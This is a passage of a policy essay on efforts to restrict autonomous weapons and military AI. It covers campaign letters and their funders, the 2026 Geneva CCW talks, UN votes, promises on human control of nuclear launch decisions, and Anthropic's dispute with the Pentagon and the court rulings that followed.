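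Some readers on the forum were disappointed. One asked whether leaving superhuman AI out of the examples would make the subject look less serious, and another objected that the central question was which lines to draw. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French centre, replied that the call was intentionally broad and that the exact wording should come from a dedicated negotiation. This is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, but the Global Call is therefore evidence of agreement that limits should exist and only very weak evidence of agreement on any particular limit.

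The laureates could write about existential threats more easily because their meeting was about nuclear war, which few people would hesitate to call one. Their declaration lists "nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI, and other existential threats" together, so signatories who doubted that AI alone could destroy humanity didn't have to raise the point. An earlier letter on existential threats, published in February 2024 by the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Santos now chairs, also named nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". The shared wording suggests that the drafters had read the same things, though it doesn't prove that anyone copied the phrase.

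The word "reckless" in the declaration serves the same purpose as "offensive" in the 2015 letter. Specialists disagree about whether AI makes nuclear command safer, so a treaty against all uses of it there would have divided them. They can all support a treaty against reckless AI until someone has to define the term. The declaration takes a firm position only on the final launch decision, and the nuclear powers' stated policies already mostly match that position.

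The organisers haven't explained why autonomous weapons are missing. The simplest explanation is that the meeting was about nuclear war and the drafters kept to that subject, although participants from AI companies and nuclear-armed states might have disagreed about the weapons.

None of the texts since 2013 objects to military AI as a whole. The campaign's founders objected to removing people from targeting decisions, and the laureates asked for restraint in the "most destabilizing" applications. None of the texts would forbid software that recommends targets, as long as a person makes the decision, so they offer little support to critics of the systems used in Gaza.

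### Shared funders and repeated names

The Future of Life Institute connects more of these efforts than any other organisation. It organised the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, and published the founders' letter on its website. Its pledge page links to the Stop Killer Robots site for further information, and the two organisations still work alongside each other for a treaty.

The institute also funds some of the expert work. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month institute-funded project on AI's effects in areas such as nuclear deterrence and autonomous weapons. The two organisations then partnered on the Washington roundtable of February 2026. The institute also supported the survey of American national security practitioners. It was a main funder of a series of meetings on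 AI in nuclear command, according to the Normandy P5 Initiative's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

Individuals also link these efforts. Russell proposed the 2015 letter and signed it along with the founders' letter, the pledge and the Global Call, so the combined total of signatures includes him four times. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Musk signed the first three letters and sat on the Future of Life Institute's board, as Fortune (2018) noted. He was also one of two funders of the $7 million in research grants that the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced a few weeks after the first letter.

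There is nothing improper about this, and coalitions usually need it. Someone has to draft the text, collect signatures and pay for meetings between people such as retired generals and humanitarian lawyers. The partners also have different strengths. Human Rights Watch knew how to get a weapons treaty through a diplomatic conference, and AI researchers could tell diplomats with some authority that the weapons were years rather than decades away. A minister who would ignore a familiar campaign group may listen to the same request from the founder of an AI company.

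The links make a count of supporters misleading. A standard statistical formula treats n correlated observations as carrying about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. There are eight texts, from 2013, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, not counting the renewed appeal. They would count as fewer than two independent statements if r were 0.5, and as a little over three if it were 0.2. Nobody has measured r, and joint letters aren't survey responses, but even moderate overlap removes most of the extra weight that eight texts seem to have over one.

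The Global Call's organisers report that the same six dangers, including lethal autonomous weapons, "surfaced independently" at every workshop held after the launch. But the campaign convened all the workshops and had already published autonomous weapons among its examples, so participants may have reached the list by themselves or read it beforehand.

The overlap doesn't mean that the Future of Life Institute manufactured the concern. The institute was founded in 2014, a year after the campaign's launch, and Altmann and Sharkey were criticising armed robots years before that. The overlap may also arise because funders look for people who already care about their subject. The institute's grants haven't bought convenient results either. Practitioners in the survey it supported were split on whether to rule out lethal autonomy, which doesn't help the institute's case for a treaty.

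Groups that reached the same view through separate traditions and without the same funders would be better evidence of independent agreement, and religious bodies are probably the best candidates. Pope Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and in 2023 Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups had called for urgent action in a joint statement. Their concern for human dignity did not come from AI researchers. But religious bodies are not fully separate from the campaign, because IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation with church roots, sat on its first steering committee.

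## What governments and companies have accepted and refused

Governments rarely deny that autonomous weapons are dangerous, but they disagree about what to do. The most heavily armed governments have mostly accepted statements of principle and refused binding rules. AI companies face the same choice on a smaller scale when a military wants to buy their software.

### Four remedies and the reasons for them

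A full ban would outlaw every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. It fits Altmann and Sauer's argument about stability best, because two fleets of such weapons can start a war their governments did not want, whether they shoot at people or at each other. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity needs only a ban on weapons that target people. Taken literally, a full ban would also outlaw the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, though few people object to those guns.

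The two-tier approach follows most directly from the argument about legal judgement, which is much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target warships. People with other concerns can also accept it, since those concerned about dignity get a ban on weapons that target people, and those worried about escalation get limits on where and for how long the remaining weapons operate. This is probably why it has attracted more support than a full ban.

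Codifying existing law means writing down how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons without adding new prohibitions. The United States and six allies proposed draft articles of this kind in 2023. This approach appeals to lawyers who think, like Schmitt, that the law already forbids the worst uses but accept that states interpret it differently. Codification would do little to limit escalation, because humanitarian law regulates how states fight rather than whether a war starts.

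Voluntary norms appeal to governments that expect the technology to change faster than a treaty could, and to scholars such as Horowitz who want rivals to begin with modest steps. Many states now refuse even these norms, though supporters often present them as the achievable option. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China did so.

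The table applies each remedy to three systems.

| Remedy | Gun defending a ship against missiles | Drone that hunts infantry | Software that recommends targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ban, taken literally | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Two-tier approach (ICRC version) | Allowed within limits | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Codifying existing law | Allowed if used lawfully | Allowed if used lawfully | Not covered, though existing law still applies |
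| Voluntary norms | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with advice on safeguards | Sometimes covered, never binding |

The text that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 had already moved towards codification. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others succeeded in removing or narrowing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also used to cover all of international law but now covers only humanitarian law.

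These cuts weakened some arguments more than others. Without ethics, the text gives no basis for the argument from dignity, and without human rights law, it offers little to people worried about police use. Removing predictability weakens the ICRC's case for banning weapons whose effects users can't foresee. The cuts barely affected the position of officials who think existing law is enough.

### A week of talks in Geneva

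The CCW's seventh review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had described it as the moment to launch negotiations on a new protocol. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Italy, France and Germany, asked for a strict mandate. The Irish-led plan would have experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United Kingdom did not join the request. The United States largely preferred to leave controls to individual states and wanted five more years of work on voluntary guidelines.

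The conference ran into trouble on the first morning, when Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons, over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Inter Press Service that delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week (*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Rauf, giving his personal views, added that many delegations regard the EU as hypocritical for speaking forcefully about Ukraine while keeping relatively quiet about Gaza and the attacks on Iran.

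Løvold reports that when the informal talks began, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By his account, the wording became steadily weaker over the next two days.

| Time | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with weaker alternatives to both words in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates |
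| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. This may have been true, or it may have been a convenient way to avoid bargaining. The chair announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m.

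Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions themselves. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing. In the same report, two EU diplomats said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, even though both had signed a joint statement calling for a strict mandate four weeks earlier.

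Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but his account of the last few hours describes only Russian objections. The United States may have been ready to accept the two o'clock text, or it may have been content to let Russia refuse it. American officials had publicly argued against a treaty for years. Klare reported that in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

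### How many states wanted a treaty?

Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler (2026) also wrote of nearly 100 countries in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, for Swiss public radio's international service, and the Guardian wrote of more than 100. These figures are close to the campaign's, though the reporters may have got them from the campaign.

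If all 98 states belonged to the CCW, they would make up 77% of its 128 members. The true share may be a little lower, since six of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted as ready to negotiate in September were not members. Support had grown quickly from about a year earlier, when only 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

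The two counts measure slightly different things. A government can support a binding instrument in principle and still dislike the timetable, the draft or the idea of negotiating without Russia. The 98 figure is good evidence that most governments would like a treaty, but weaker evidence that all 98 would sign a particular one.

### What the new mandate requires

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other sources support the central point of his account. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Rauf quotes the same wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and, like Løvold, says that Russia insisted on dropping prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold is the main source for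 the sequence of drafts during the night.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, by contrast welcomed the mandate to start drafting an instrument as "a significant step forward", in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* adds that she wanted states to start work the following Monday.

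Under the previous mandate, experts only had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Under the new one, they have to produce the instrument itself. This is some progress, but the experts still don't know whether the result will be a treaty.

The verb in the Geneva mandate may matter less than Russia and its opponents seemed to think. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a "convention", while the Geneva mandate uses the word "instrument", which could equally be a protocol, a political declaration or a code of conduct.

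The mandate requires states to hold meetings in 2027 and 2028 and the experts to report back. It does not require any state to stop developing, testing or using any weapon in the meantime. If the experts produce a draft protocol, CCW members will have to adopt it by consensus, and it will then bind only the states that ratify it.

Unanimous agreement would be hard to reach. Suppose Russia and the six other states that reportedly resisted binding rules each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a protocol in 2028. The chance of all seven accepting would be only about 21%. The true chance could be higher because some would follow Washington, but 80% seems generous for Russia.

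### Negotiating without the holdouts

Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must now work on it elsewhere. Rauf expects them to wait to see whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce anything, and thinks that whether they leave will then depend on the political will of the pro-treaty majority.

The model is the "Oslo process" on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. After a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. States could also use the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. They did this with nuclear weapons and in 2017 adopted a treaty banning them, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

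The Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament pointed out in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW's members include every major military power. States that left the CCW would lose this main attraction, but they could write stronger rules and finish them sooner.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on why someone wants a treaty. Humanitarian campaigners can gain a lot from one that the great powers reject, because it would bind its members and might stigmatise the weapons enough that other states used them less. Supporters of the landmine convention say this happened with mines. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because anyone can recognise a landmine, but a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

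A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the arms race that most worries security scholars, though it could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons to smaller states. Aguirre and others see a treaty as practice for governing advanced AI. They would learn something about drafting rules from a treaty without these countries, but not how to get rival great powers to accept them.

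### Votes in New York

The General Assembly has been much more open to new rules than the CCW. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons that set up the New York consultations of 2025. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later 164 states supported a further resolution, which urged the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. Six states opposed it, including Russia and, this time, the United States.

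These resolutions require UN staff to organise meetings and write reports, but they don't require any government to change its weapons. They are mainly useful as a record of opinion, and only a limited one, because voting for more discussion commits a government to very little. Some of the 164 governments later resisted binding rules in Geneva.

In late 2025 the Assembly also passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, asking nuclear-armed states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and to say so in their published policies. More than 110 states voted for the resolution. The United States and Russia voted against it, and dozens of other states abstained.

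The US vote against the resolution shows that a state can accept a principle at home and refuse to let other states hold it to that principle. Washington's own policy is against letting machines launch missiles, so its vote doesn't mean it wants them to. Governments vote against resolutions for many reasons, including a dislike of being told what to publish about their nuclear forces.

### Promises about nuclear launch

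President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not need approval from either legislature. It does not allow either country to inspect the other's command systems, and it does not legally bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later.

AI Frontiers summarises Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 as a call to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Congress wrote the section as a statement of policy for the armed forces, so it sets no penalty for ignoring it. A later Congress can repeal it, and it has no force outside the United States.

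Both promises concern the decision to launch, and neither limits the use of AI to detect attacks or advise leaders. A president could keep both promises and still order a strike because an AI program had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

AI Frontiers argues that the Lima agreement was easy because neither leader would have considered giving up the decision anyway. That seems right, but officials could still cite the promise if their own government later proposed an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Perimetr. More demanding promises would cover AI used for warning and advice. For example, each state could commit to never treating an attack warning as confirmed based on a single AI system.

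### Anthropic and the Pentagon

WILPF observed that autonomous weapons were at the centre of public attention shortly before the Geneva experts met in March 2026. Much of that attention came from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

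Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the best current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, did not call them wrong in principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His objection to surveillance was about values. AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life, and can do this for a whole population.

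Anthropic's conclusion about autonomous weapons overlaps with that of the human-rights case, but its reasons are different. Its stated objection would weaken as the technology improved, while Human Rights Watch would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Anthropic's reasoning is closest to Scharre's concern about unreliable weapons and to Horowitz's observation that armed forces don't want unreliable weapons either.

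The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. The last point is a serious one, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation.

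The reply is weaker on what "lawful" excludes. No American law forbids autonomous weapons as such, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Agencies can also lawfully buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. Anthropic's two conditions would have added no restrictions if the law had already clearly prohibited everything they covered. This contract dispute and the treaty talks in Geneva involve the same disagreement over whether existing law is enough.

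On 27 February, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. That wording permits more than Anthropic wanted to allow, since an officer can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

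### Letters from employees

In an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's position and asked their own leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to split the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. This is the same security dilemma that states face, except that the companies risk losing contracts rather than a war.

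In 2018, several thousand Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons, but Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

The main weakness of restraint by companies is that an armed force can get what one company refuses to supply from any capable competitor that accepts. A treaty that needs consensus is also vulnerable to a single party, since one state can block it. Restraint by a single supplier works best when its product is clearly better than the alternatives, and only until a rival catches up. Law could solve this problem by applying the same limits to every supplier, and Congress could set those limits without waiting for Russia to agree.

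### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations against the company under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

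The rulings differ, but both can stand because they concern separate designations. The appeals court's reasoning might apply to any AI supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon, not only Anthropic, because most companies that supply advanced AI can update, restrict or withdraw their models. A company considering conditions on the military use of its software now has to take into account that it could be designated.

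On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report in The Next Web. The ruling against the company was still in force in mid-November. Neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the Pentagon can still refuse Anthropic's conditions and buy from another company.
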